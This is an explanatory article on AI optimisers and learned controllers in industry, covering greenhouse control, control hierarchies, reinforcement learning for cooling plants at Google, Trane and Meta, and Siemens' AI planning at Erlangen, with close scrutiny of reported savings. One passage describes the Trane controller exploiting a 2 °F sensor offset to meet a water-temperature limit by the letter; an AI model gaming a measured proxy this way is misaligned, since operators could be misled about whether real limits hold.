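# AI that coordinates factories, farms and infrastructure, and the risks of optimising whole systems

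## What it means for AI to run an industrial or farming system

Automatic control predates AI. A thermostat turns on a boiler when a room gets cold, and a float valve shuts the inlet when a tank is full. AI adds a model that learns from a plant's operating records, and software that uses the model to choose what the plant should do next. This software, which engineers call an optimiser, chooses the actions that score best on a stated objective, such as a low energy bill or a high output. These optimisers now advise on, and in some places directly control, chemical works, greenhouses, warehouses, the heating and cooling of large buildings, and parts of the electricity supply.

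An engineer can estimate how much the software saves in one plant by comparing energy bills from before and after it was installed. It is much harder to tell whether those savings last when thousands of such systems run at once, trade with one another and draw on the same power lines. Answering that starts with understanding how a single system works.

### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a gas boiler heats a greenhouse through hot-water pipes, and a computer sets the water temperature every fifteen minutes. The grower has told it to minimise the gas bill without letting the air fall below 18 °C. At 6 pm, sensors measure 18.6 °C inside and 3 °C outside. The computer has a model of how fast this greenhouse warms and cools, trained on months of records. It uses the model to predict what each setting would do by 6:15.

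| Water temperature | Predicted air temperature at 6:15 | Gas cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 17.8 °C | €1.60 |
| 55 °C | 18.2 °C | €1.90 |
| 60 °C | 18.6 °C | €2.20 |
| 65 °C | 19.0 °C | €2.50 |

The cheapest setting would break the limit, so the optimiser picks 55 °C and sends that setting to the boiler, which burns gas until the water reaches that temperature. At 6:15 the thermometer reads 18.0 °C. The wind has picked up, and the glass is losing heat faster than the model predicted.

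The software now includes the missing 0.2 °C in its next calculation. This is closed-loop control, in which equipment carries out the system's decisions and the measured results feed into its next ones. The new round starts from the actual 18.0 °C, and the software can also assume that the wind will last and subtract 0.2 °C from each new prediction. With that correction, water at 60 °C, which would otherwise have seemed warm enough, is predicted to leave the air just below the limit, so the optimiser chooses 65 °C. A program that fixed the whole evening's settings at six o'clock would have let the house fall below 18 °C and stay there.

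In this example the gas bill is the objective and 18 °C is a constraint, a limit the optimiser may not cross. The grower wants a healthy crop that sells for more than it cost. The bill and the thermometer reading are proxies, measurable stand-ins that capture only part of that goal. Cool, still air is damp and mould grows on damp leaves, but the table has no column for humidity. A single thermometer in the middle of the house doesn't measure the cold row along the north wall. And because warmth above 18 °C raises the bill and the objective gives no credit for it, the optimiser will hold the air close to the limit night after night, where a cautious grower would have left a margin.

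Some harms fall outside the greenhouse. The neighbours breathe the boiler's exhaust, and the gas network comes under strain if every grower in the district starts a boiler at six. Harms like these, which fall on someone or something the objective does not count, are called externalities. The grower can add a humidity limit or a price on exhaust, but only after thinking of it. There is a proof that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective hard enough eventually leaves people worse off.

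### The layers of a plant

The greenhouse computer sent a target, or setpoint, to a simpler controller that operated the gas valve. Large industrial plants divide the work in the same way, but with more layers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement in the chemical industry.

At the bottom, fast loops act on valves, pumps and heaters within seconds. Most of them are PID controllers, after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in their formula. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, give it as

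u = u₀ + K_P·e + K_I·Σe·Δt + K_D·(de/dt)

where u is the control signal, u₀ the signal that would hold the plant steady at its target, and e the gap between the measurement and the target. The three corrections respond to the gap now, to the gap as it has piled up over time, and to how quickly it is changing. An engineer sets the three K values by hand, often with some labour. The formula contains no forecast and no notion of cost.

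A supervisory controller sits above the fast loops and steers the plant towards its setpoints, looking some way ahead. In buildings, this layer has minutes to calculate each adjustment because rooms warm slowly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes sensors that log every minute and an optimiser that acts every few minutes. The next layer is plant-wide optimisation, which works out the most profitable operating point from current prices every few hours or days. Scheduling and company planning sit above that. In an example from *Hierarchical planning-scheduling-control* (2023), the planning layer divides production among three sites, the scheduling layer fits one site's batches onto two machines, and the control layer runs each batch. Every layer treats the targets from above as given, so a fast loop can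 hold a badly chosen setpoint as accurately as a good one.

Learned models now operate at nearly every level, but the type of model varies by level. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, places predictive models mainly on the plant floor and in site-wide supervision, where they spot failing equipment or forecast maintenance. It places large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly in the business offices, where they often work on data exported from the plant.

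Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four ways to use a controller that learns by trial: it can tune the K values of an existing loop, replace the loop, work jointly with a predictive controller, or choose the setpoints and schedules. The choice matters for safety because a learner that replaces the loop operates the valve directly, while one that only picks setpoints still has a conventional loop beneath it.

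### Four kinds of software

The most limited use of a learned model is forecasting, where the model only estimates a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, gives the output of neural networks and similar models to human forecasters, who decide the final figure, according to S&P Global (2023).

Model predictive control also uses its predictions to choose actions. At each step it simulates the plant over some future period, searches for the sequence of moves that scores best without breaking a constraint, applies only the first move, then measures the plant and starts again. The greenhouse was a version that looked one step ahead. The model has traditionally been a set of physical equations. Engineers now also use neural networks, as Xiao and Wu describe in the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), because these can capture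 behaviour that is hard to write as equations. But control degrades when conditions differ from the network's training data. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) finds this weakness across the field.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, so that it learns which action to take in each state. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives a teaching example in which the state is a reactor's temperature and concentration. High coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times in ten and otherwise changes nothing, and the system receives a penalty for straying from the target. After enough trials it learns a policy, a rule that maps any state to an action. Reinforcement learning does most of its computing beforehand, in training,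 whereas model predictive control does its heavy computing at every step. Reinforcement learning handles hard limits less well, however. Brandner and Lucia point out that in practice designers mostly write limits into the reward as penalties, so a large enough gain can outweigh a violation.

Training a controller with machine learning is not always worth the effort. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a test to run before any training. The test compares, in simulation, an ordinary predictive controller with an imaginary one that knows every disturbance in advance. If the ordinary controller's total penalty is 100 and the all-knowing one's is 98, perfect knowledge would reduce the penalty by only 2 per cent, so a learner could gain little. If the gap is wide, the test checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern, because a learner cannot learn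 from random noise. On the paper's benchmarks, the test identified unpromising cases up to 21 times faster than training a learner did.

Language-model agents are the newest addition to these systems. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which one agent watches the sensors for readings outside the permitted range and another proposes corrections. A digital twin, a computer model of the plant kept up to date with its data, simulates each correction before it is sent to the real equipment. Such agents are too slow for fast control loops. In *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026) tested a group of language-model agents at a working mine run by the company Eramet. The agents took between 70 and 130 seconds to answer each of four sample questions from dispatchers, at a median cost of 36 US cents. The conventional system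 still handled control at the scale of milliseconds. The trial measured the agents' cost and response time, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether they made the mine run better.

### Why repetition helps and surprise does not

Much of industry does the same thing again and again. A maker of antibiotics fills a vessel, runs the reaction, empties the vessel and starts over. Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, split whatever disturbs batch number k into two parts:

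d_k = d̄_k + v_k

The term d̄_k recurs from batch to batch with only slight changes, and v_k is random. If the steam pressure always drops twenty minutes into a batch, the controller can use the error from last night's batch to open the valve earlier tonight. The random part of one batch doesn't help predict the next, so the controller can only react to it as it occurs. Greenhouses and dairy barns have some of the same advantage because their cycles repeat daily. A wheat field yields one harvest a year, so a controller would have only ten examples to learn from after a decade.

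Even a plant that does repetitive work changes over time as pipes foul, equipment ages and engineers alter the design, according to Himmel and colleagues. Old records then no longer match the plant, and collecting new data may require experiments that often stop production. Random trial and error on a live reactor is also dangerous, so Lin and colleagues start training their learner offline, with a conventional control method to guide it.

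Distribution shift is a change in conditions that takes a learned model outside the data it was trained on. It can happen slowly, as when pipes foul, or overnight, as it did on American electricity grids in December 2022, when winter storm Elliott coincided with a holiday weekend. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, forecast a peak of about 127,000 megawatts for 23 December. Demand reached about 136,000, according to the American Public Power Association's account of PJM's later report; S&P Global (2023), written before that report, gave 140,500. PJM explained that "the model had never seen the conditions". The Midcontinent operator, MISO, searched its December records and found no day with temperatures close to those it expected.

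Temperatures in New England strayed less far from normal, so the software there had more similar days to draw on, and its forecast of the peak was nearly exact. New England homes also rely less on electric heating, so the weather doesn't fully explain the difference. Not every error that week came from distribution shift. The Texas operator attributed part of its error to a software upgrade that counted the effect of the holidays twice, although the supplier replied that Texas had not been using its forecasts during the storm.

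Grid operators typically judge a forecasting model by its average percentage error, which hides this kind of failure. They aim for 3 per cent or less, but errors during Winter Storm Elliott reached 9 per cent. Alison Silverstein, a former adviser to US energy regulators, told S&P Global that the size of the misses matters, not the mean. The average is only a proxy for reliable supply, so a model can score well on it for years and still fail on the coldest night. The problem is worse in factories, because a well-run plant has few accidents on record for a model to learn from.

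### How much the software may do

A good model does not have to be given much power. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what a system is capable of. In a plant the decision comes down to four degrees of authority:

- Observe: the software monitors and diagnoses, and changes nothing.
- Recommend: it proposes a setting, and a person decides and makes the change.
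- Act with approval: it makes the change itself once a person has said yes.
- Act alone within limits: it makes changes unasked, inside a range that people have fixed beforehand.

Much of the AI now entering heavy industry recommends actions rather than taking them. The German chemical company Evonik announced in November 2026 that it had put learned process models into live use at Marl and Antwerp. The models propose operating conditions within seconds and operators review them, as Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports; steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 per cent after a model-based dashboard was introduced. The platform that Honeywell plans for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria will likewise help engineers weigh adjustments, according to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*. But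 Evonik is already developing a way to transfer results automatically to its plant controls, so that its system would do more than recommend.

The Eramet system offers the three higher degrees as settings, which its managers can choose for each agent and type of situation. Its automatic mode covers only actions that people have authorised in advance and can undo. The design includes an independent check against safety rules, but this was not yet running in the prototype, so for now the protection depends entirely on the settings.

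CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An operator who has accepted five hundred sound proposals in a row may not check the next one carefully, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can miss errors the AI fails to detect. This is one reason plants also keep safety interlocks, separate devices that shut equipment down regardless of the optimiser's output.

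### Three scales of risk

*Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) ranks language-model agents on a scale from assisting an operator with single tools to coordinating many processes and information systems at once. An agent with authority over a chain of plants can cause a wider range of harm than one with authority over a single boiler.

When a single optimiser runs a system, the danger is a poor objective. For example, an optimiser set to minimise a greenhouse's gas use may let mould spoil the crop. The damage is mostly local, and the grower who chose the objective can see the damage and change the objective. Externalities are the exception, because they fall on people who did not set the objective and may have no way to correct it.

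When many optimisers run at once, their interaction can cause problems even if each one does exactly what its owner wants. If every greenhouse shifts its electric pumps to the cheapest hour, that hour stops being cheap and the local power line may overload. Supply chains have long had a related problem, the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shop to wholesaler to factory. CISA lists a higher risk of cascading failure as a possible result of AI that couples actions more tightly. In a cascading failure, one part fails and overloads other parts or gives them wrong information, and they then fail too. Tests on a single plant will tend to miss these problems. The optimisers also create distribution shift for one another, since each learned from a period when the others behaved differently or did not exist.

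At the largest scale, a whole economy cannot do without the software. The systems may work well for years, but the economy becomes less resilient, meaning less able to keep working through a shock or recover from one. CISA warns that plant staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails, though it cites no incident. A single plant that has lost these skills can borrow experienced operators from a neighbour, but this is impossible if every plant has lost them.

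## Cooling plants run by reinforcement learning

Large buildings and data centres get rid of heat with a chiller plant. Pumps send cold water through the building, where it absorbs heat from the air. The warmed water returns to chillers, which work like large refrigerators and move the heat into a second loop of water. That loop runs to cooling towers outside, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. The machines affect one another, so cooling the tower water further takes more fan power but reduces the power the chillers need. Engineers normally write fixed rules to choose the setpoints. Since 2016 several companies have let a learned model choose them, and the best measurements of AI in closed-loop control of industrial equipment now come from cooling.

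### Google's data centres

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes Google's first system, which made recommendations using neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. The objective was power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use, so a perfect score is 1. One group of networks predicted future PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would break an operating limit. At a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent.

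*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's operators learned some new practices from the system but found its recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so Google let the software act directly. Every five minutes it took a snapshot of the sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met the safety constraints. It dropped any action whose effect it could not predict with confidence. The chosen actions then had to pass two checks, one against limits the operators had written and another by the data centre's local control system. Operators could switch from AI control to the ordinary rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, even though this reduced the savings.

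The improvement in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute this to the growing amount of data. But the weather also changed over those months, and one thing the system learned was to make colder water than usual in winter. Comparing the plant with its past performance cannot easily separate the effect of more data from that of the weather.

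### The controller in two commercial buildings

The fullest account of the method comes from Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand in such places rises and falls with the number of people inside, whereas a Google data centre's demand is fairly steady. The team set up the problem as follows:

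- State: 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures and water flows, recorded every five minutes.
- Action: 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps and towers to run.
- Reward: the plant's electricity use over the five minutes, with a minus sign.
- Constraints: 59 limits on the actions themselves and 24 on what the sensors read afterwards.

The controller looks for the policy that maximises

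E[Σ γᵗ·r_t], subject to x ≤ a_t ≤ y and c(s_t, s_{t+1}, …) ≤ u

where r_t is the reward at step t, γ sets how much later rewards count, a_t is the action, x and y are its permitted range, and c is some function of future sensor readings, such as the highest water temperature, that must stay below u. The software can guarantee the limits on actions because it never proposes anything outside them. It can only predict whether the later readings will stay within bounds. In practice the team gave every step equal weight and stopped the sum after 15 minutes, partly because building managers found a fixed period easier to understand.

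Ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights make the predictions. Each takes the 50 readings and a candidate action and produces 25 numbers: the average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained readings will reach. The average of the ten outputs, μ, is the prediction. Their spread, σ, indicates how far to trust it, since the outputs tend to differ more for actions that are rare in the data.

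Every five minutes the software generates up to 100,000 permitted actions. It discards any action for which μ + σ, the predicted value plus its spread, exceeds the limit on a constrained reading, so an uncertain prediction needs a wider margin. From the rest it usually picks the action with the lowest μ + σ for energy. One time in twenty it explores, favouring actions with a low μ − σ instead. Suppose setting A should draw 400 kW with a spread of 30, and setting B 410 kW with a spread of 5. Normally the software compares 430 with 415 and picks B. In an exploring round it compares 370 with 405 and favours A. If it tries A, the result shows whether A does use less power. The networks retrain every day on the new data.

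The algorithm plans over a short horizon and searches again at every step, so it is close to model predictive control with a learned model. That may be why it is disputed whether Google's earlier system counts as reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to Google's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count Google's system as reinforcement learning until a primary source establishes that it was more than predictive control.

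### Old records and new trials

The team started with less than a year of records from the existing rules. These were poor training data because fixed rules respond to the same situation in the same way every time, so many settings hardly varied. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the actions, so they were useless for choosing actions even though their average error was low.

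Luo and colleagues caught the fault by testing the networks on relationships that engineers already understood. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), but less when it needs 800 tons. A network failed the test if its prediction did not move in the right direction. The team narrowed the set of inputs until the networks' predictions responded to the actions, even when that increased the average error. They eventually discarded the old records, although there were about ten times as many of them, and trained only on data from the new controller's operation, which grew by some 300 samples a day.

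To measure savings, the researchers had the learned controller and Trane's rules run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. They dropped the first two hours after every handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers within each group. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did.

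The savings were largest in cool weather at light loads. On hot days with heavy loads, the machines run near capacity, which leaves the controller fewer options. The average savings therefore overstate how much such controllers would help an electricity grid that is strained on summer afternoons.

Much of the work went into defining the constraints. Building managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw it but had never had to describe every one mathematically. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other, which left no permitted action and returned control to the old rule-based controller. Others were so strict that the old controller broke them too. The team and Trane revised these limits together.

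The plant also kept changing. A fouled chiller abruptly regains its efficiency after cleaning, sensors drift until someone recalibrates them, and engineers changed the software that passed commands to the equipment several times during the trials. In cold weather a plant may switch to cooling its water without the chillers' compressors, which changes the available actions and the limits. The controller had to search through its options within a minute.

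Some decisions were too slow for the learner to handle. A pump responds within five minutes, but a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so the team used handwritten rules to decide how many chillers to run. They left the order in which the chillers start out of the experiment because it changes only every few weeks. No off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked, but the trials were too short to show which of the many fixes had mattered.

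In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) warn that a policy trained at one facility may fail at another that differs only slightly. They built a simulator partly for this reason. This risk limits how cheaply operators can extend the savings to other facilities.

### Learning only from logs

A controller that tries something uncertain one time in twenty is hard to accept in a data centre full of customers' servers. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their controller entirely on logged data. They rejected simulators because these take a lot of work to calibrate and still don't match a real server room closely enough.

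The site was a commercial data centre in China, where two rooms held the servers of a large video-sharing website. Each room had 10 or 11 air-cooling units, in which a fan blows air over pipes of chilled water, and a PID loop ran each unit separately. The new controller set the fan speed and water valve of several units together. It learned from 20 months of logs for one room and 15 for the other. Leaving out a constant and a similar penalty on the air leaving each unit, its reward was

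r = −β₁·Σv³ − β₂·Σ ln(1 + e^(T−ρ)) − β₃·Σo

where v is a fan's speed, o is how far a valve is open, T is the temperature at a sensor in the cold aisle, from which the servers draw air, and ρ is the limit there. The β values set the weight of each term. The cube is there because a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10 per cent saves about 27 per cent. The temperature penalty is close to zero well below the limit and climbs steadily above it. Brandner and Lucia's warning about limits written as penalties applies here. On a small test installation, though, multiplying the temperature penalty by five or ten made little difference to energy use, and the aisle stayed within its limit each time.

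A system that learns from logs can give a falsely high score to an action that nobody tried, and it has no new experience to correct the error. The usual remedy is to keep the system close to the logged actions, but that also keeps it close to the old controller's behaviour. Zhan and colleagues used physics to let it move somewhat further from the logged actions.

They first gave the model a map of the room that linked each sensor to its neighbours and to the nearby cooling units, so it did not have to work out from scratch which fan cools which aisle. Then they added a rule about time. The model compresses the readings into a state z and the settings into an action a. One function, f, predicts the change from z to the next state z′, and another, g, starts at z′ and predicts the change back. The two should mirror each other:

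f(z, a) = −g(z′, a)

The basic laws of physics have this symmetry, but heat does not flow from cold air to hot on its own, so the equation is mainly a check that the model is consistent. Training penalises any mismatch, including when the learner proposes an action missing from the logs, which steers the learner away from actions the model cannot describe consistently. In tests on the small installation, the controller saved less energy without this rule.

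The tests ran for more than 2,000 hours in total during 2024. The data centre's operator let the researchers control four units per room at first, then six, then all of them. The controller mostly slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly. For each kilowatt-hour the servers used, the cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less electricity than under the PID loops, and the cold aisles never passed their 25 °C limit. On the small installation, two other reinforcement learning methods saved energy but let the aisle get too warm.

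### Deployments up to 2026

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that sets how much outside air the fans push through a data centre. Engineers trained it in a physics-based simulation of the building, which let them include weather that the site had not yet experienced and so reduce the risk of distribution shift. In a pilot that began in 2021, the fans used 20 per cent less energy and the site used 4 per cent less water. By 2024 Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

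The newest deployments cool the chips that run AI. When a large training job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but a PID loop on the liquid cooling reacts three to five minutes late because it responds only after the coolant warms. Phaidra (2026), a Seattle company, announced in March that its reinforcement learning agent instead monitors the power draw of the server racks and adjusts the cooling in under ten seconds. In live tests, the temperature overshot its target by 75 to 80 per cent less than under a well-tuned PID loop. Steadier temperatures save energy only if operators then choose to run their cooling water warmer. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, is extending the agent across its liquid-cooled data centres.

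Other projects are at an earlier stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a joint trial due to start in July 2026. Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%* reports a saving of up to 25 per cent in a simulated facility in Houston. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

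### Why cooling suited the method

Cooling suits reinforcement learning for several reasons that have little to do with the choice of algorithm. One company usually owns the plant, sets the objective and pays the bill, so nobody has to negotiate over who benefits. A meter measures progress every few minutes. Engineers already know most of the limits, even if writing them down takes months.

The old controller also stays in place. In the Trane buildings, it took over automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could find no permitted action, and a person at Trane had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. A mistake could waste some energy or make the building less comfortable for a while, but it was unlikely to leave the building without cooling. A shared power grid or a chain of suppliers has fewer of these advantages, in part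 because it has no single owner.

### Savings compared with what?

Nobody can observe how much energy a plant would have used on the same day under its old controller, so every saving is a comparison with an estimate. The main results rest on quite different comparisons:

| Source | Saving | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | 40% | Cooling energy | Same site with recommendations off |
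| Gamble and Gao | 12%, rising to about 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | Past performance |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Energy used by the chiller plant | Tuned rules on alternate days |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | Energy of air-cooling units relative to servers | PID loops on two days in May |
| Meta | 20% | Energy used by supply fans | Original control system |

A saving can look larger or smaller depending on what it is measured against. Evans and Gao equate their 40 per cent cut in cooling energy with a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead, the part of the score above 1. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6 per cent of the site's electricity. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40 per cent figure because it had no peer review and could not be reproduced.

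The savings also depend on how good the old controller was. Trane's rules had been tuned before the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. But an owner could buy a tune-up without the AI, and a before-and-after comparison would include the gains from tuning in the AI's savings.

The PID figures for the Chinese data centre come from parts of two days, 5 and 6 May. Over the next three days, the policy controlled four units and saved 14 to 18 per cent. The highest savings, 20 and 21 per cent, came in the autumn, when the policy controlled every unit, so both the season and the number of units had changed. In a fairer test, the policy ran for two weeks from mid-June and the PID loops ran for the next two. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

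Savings can also be overstated if only the controlled area is measured. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulated a building in Indiana during a cold snap. An optimiser controlled the heating in one quarter of the floor, and an ordinary controller handled the rest. The optimiser let its quarter cool slightly, which cut the heating cost there from $10.17 to $8.34, or 18 per cent. Heat then leaked in from the other rooms and raised their heating cost by $1.21, so the whole building saved 62 cents, about 1.5 per cent.

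They also proved a general result. When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building,

overestimate ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀

where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and the rest of the building, and α₁₀ how easily it passes between that room and the outdoors. In the example the ratio is 2, so the apparent saving is about three times the real one. For a room with no outside wall, α₁₀ is zero and the whole saving is fictitious.

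Zhan and colleagues avoided this error within each server room by counting all the cooling units, including those still under PID control. However, they did not count the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water, which could have used more electricity because the policy had opened the water valves. The pump speed and the temperature of the incoming water were stable before and after the switch, which is reassuring but indirect evidence, because neither measures the chillers' electricity use. The cooling units they controlled used about 4 to 6 per cent as much electricity as the servers, so the best results saved electricity equal to roughly 1 per cent of the servers' consumption.

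Weak comparisons are common. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings and judged that 71 per cent used methods that may give unreliable estimates. Among the rest, commercial buildings cut costs by an average of 13 per cent, weighted towards longer tests. The results from Trane's two buildings fit that figure well, and 13 per cent is a safer guide than Google's 40 per cent. Only 13 of the papers reported or discussed what the systems cost to install and run.

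### What the energy objective leaves out

Cooling towers consume water, and the learned controller in the Trane buildings often ran them harder to reduce the load on the chillers. Luo and colleagues reported only energy, so it is unknown whether this used more water. Zhan and colleagues did not measure water use either. Meta measured it and reported a 4 per cent saving, much smaller than its saving in fan energy. In a dry region, extra water use would leave less for everyone else who draws on the same supply.

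The Trane trials accounted for equipment wear only through constraints, such as the two-hour rule for chillers. In the Chinese data centre, some fans that had run at nearly constant speed under PID control now changed speed throughout the day. The software averaged its last five decisions to smooth its commands. However, the study did not measure wear, and a two-week run would have been too short to reveal it.

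Even a stated limit depends on the accuracy of its sensor. In one of the Trane buildings, the main water supply had a limit of 45 °F, and a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F while still satisfying the limit. Luo and colleagues count this as a success because the main sensor defined the limit. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have pushed the water past its real limit while every reading looked correct.

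PUE has a similar weakness as a proxy. Servers have their own fans, which speed up in warm air, and PUE counts the fans' electricity as computing. A data centre can therefore improve its PUE by running warmer, even though its servers then use more power.

An efficient cooling plant may not reduce a site's total electricity use. Phaidra presents better cooling as a way to free more of a site's available power for AI computing. An operator who uses the savings that way gets more computing from the same grid connection but draws as much electricity as before.

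## AI planning at the Siemens factory in Erlangen

In a factory that makes many products, hundreds of orders need the same machines, workers and parts, so speeding up one order usually delays another. Siemens has this problem at its electronics factory in Erlangen, in southern Germany, where about 1,000 people make equipment such as the frequency converters that control the speed of electric motors. Machine Design's *Factory Tour* describes the core challenge there as making many variants in small numbers.

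In January 2026 Siemens and the chip company Nvidia announced that Erlangen would become the first of a series of factories run largely by AI. They planned an "AI Brain" that would continuously analyse a digital twin of the factory, test improvements on it, and apply the successful ones on the shop floor. In October Siemens presented the first two applications, which the companies had tested in live production. One prepares the inspection of new circuit boards and the other helps plan production.

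### One order through the factory

Suppose a customer orders 400 frequency converters with a circuit board that the factory has never built. An AI agent generates several production scenarios, which might include building the 400 this week and delaying another customer's order, splitting the work between two lines, or waiting for parts that arrive on Monday. It shows the planners how each scenario would affect a set of performance targets. The factory's digital twin simulates a proposal before anyone carries it out. The simulation covers the effect on other orders, according to Alexander Levi's *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision rests with a person"). A planner then settles the plan in dialogue with the agents, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Industrie* (2026), so the agents can only make recommendations.

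Siemens does not explain how the agent composes a schedule. Nvidia describes one possible method in a guide to supply chain planning, where a language model translates a request in plain words into a mathematical problem and passes it to a separate solver. For a factory, the problem might be to minimise

Σ c_jm·x_jm + Σ p_j·L_j, subject to Σ_j h_jm·x_jm ≤ H_m for every line m

where x_jm is the number of boards for order j built on line m, c_jm the cost of each, L_j the number of days by which order j is late, and p_j the penalty per day. Each board takes h_jm hours, and line m has H_m hours available. Further constraints would make sure that every order is complete and that the parts are in stock. The solver is reliable, but the translation may not be. If the language model leaves out a constraint, the solver finds the best answer to the wrong problem. A simulation can catch such a mistake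 only if the digital twin includes whatever the model forgot.

The inspection system also has to be set up for the new board. Cameras photograph each board as it comes off the line, and software compares the picture with a perfect reference, the "golden board". Engineers used to need a physical board for this setup. Siemens says the preparation took several weeks, while Rhein-Zeitung reports several hours each time, with production stopped. The longer figure may describe the wait for the first prototype of a new product, and the shorter one may describe teaching the system each new variant by hand.

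Design & Reuse's *Siemens and NVIDIA advance AI-powered PCB inspection from Digital Twin to factory* describes the new procedure. A product database supplies the board's design and parts list, and a second program checks this information and assembles it into a digital twin. Nvidia's image-generating software, Cosmos, uses the twin to produce realistic pictures of the golden board and of boards with defects. Engineers use these pictures to calibrate the inspection machine before the first of the 400 boards exists. Once production starts, another AI check examines whatever the cameras flag and helps determine whether the defect is real.

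### What the percentages cover

Siemens has published five figures for the two applications, and they are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it covers | How Siemens presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 85% less engineering effort | Preparing production and inspection of new boards | "Can reduce" in one release, a project target in another |
| Up to 40% shorter time to market | Preparing new boards | Possible gain |
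| More than 40% fewer false calls | Good boards that the inspection wrongly flags | Project target |
| More than 5% better first-pass yield | Boards that pass inspection the first time | Project target |
| Up to 20% lower costs | Production planning with the agent | Possible gain |

Levi points out that the shorter time to market applies only to preparing new products. Once the 400 converters are in production, the factory builds them no faster than before. The 20 per cent figure is harder to interpret because Siemens does not say which costs the figure includes.

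None of the five is a measured average over a stated period. Siemens reports that productivity at Erlangen rises by 7 per cent a year, but this figure covers the whole factory, including the effects of more than 100 AI algorithms already in use and every other kind of improvement, so it does not measure what the two new applications contribute.

The target for false calls matters because checking them can take a lot of labour. At another of its plants, in Rastatt, Siemens found that only 60 per cent of boards passed inspection the first time, and that 97.5 per cent of the rest were false calls. Out of every 1,000 boards, the cameras flagged 400 for operators to check by hand, and 390 of those were good. Cutting false calls by 40 per cent would have spared the operators 156 checks.

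Neither false calls nor first-pass yield measures how many faulty boards pass inspection. If the cameras at Rastatt had become less sensitive and passed five of the ten faulty boards, both figures would have improved. The additional AI check could not have found those five, because it examines only what the cameras have flagged. Training on generated pictures also risks distribution shift, since the defects a worn machine produces may look different from the ones the software generated.

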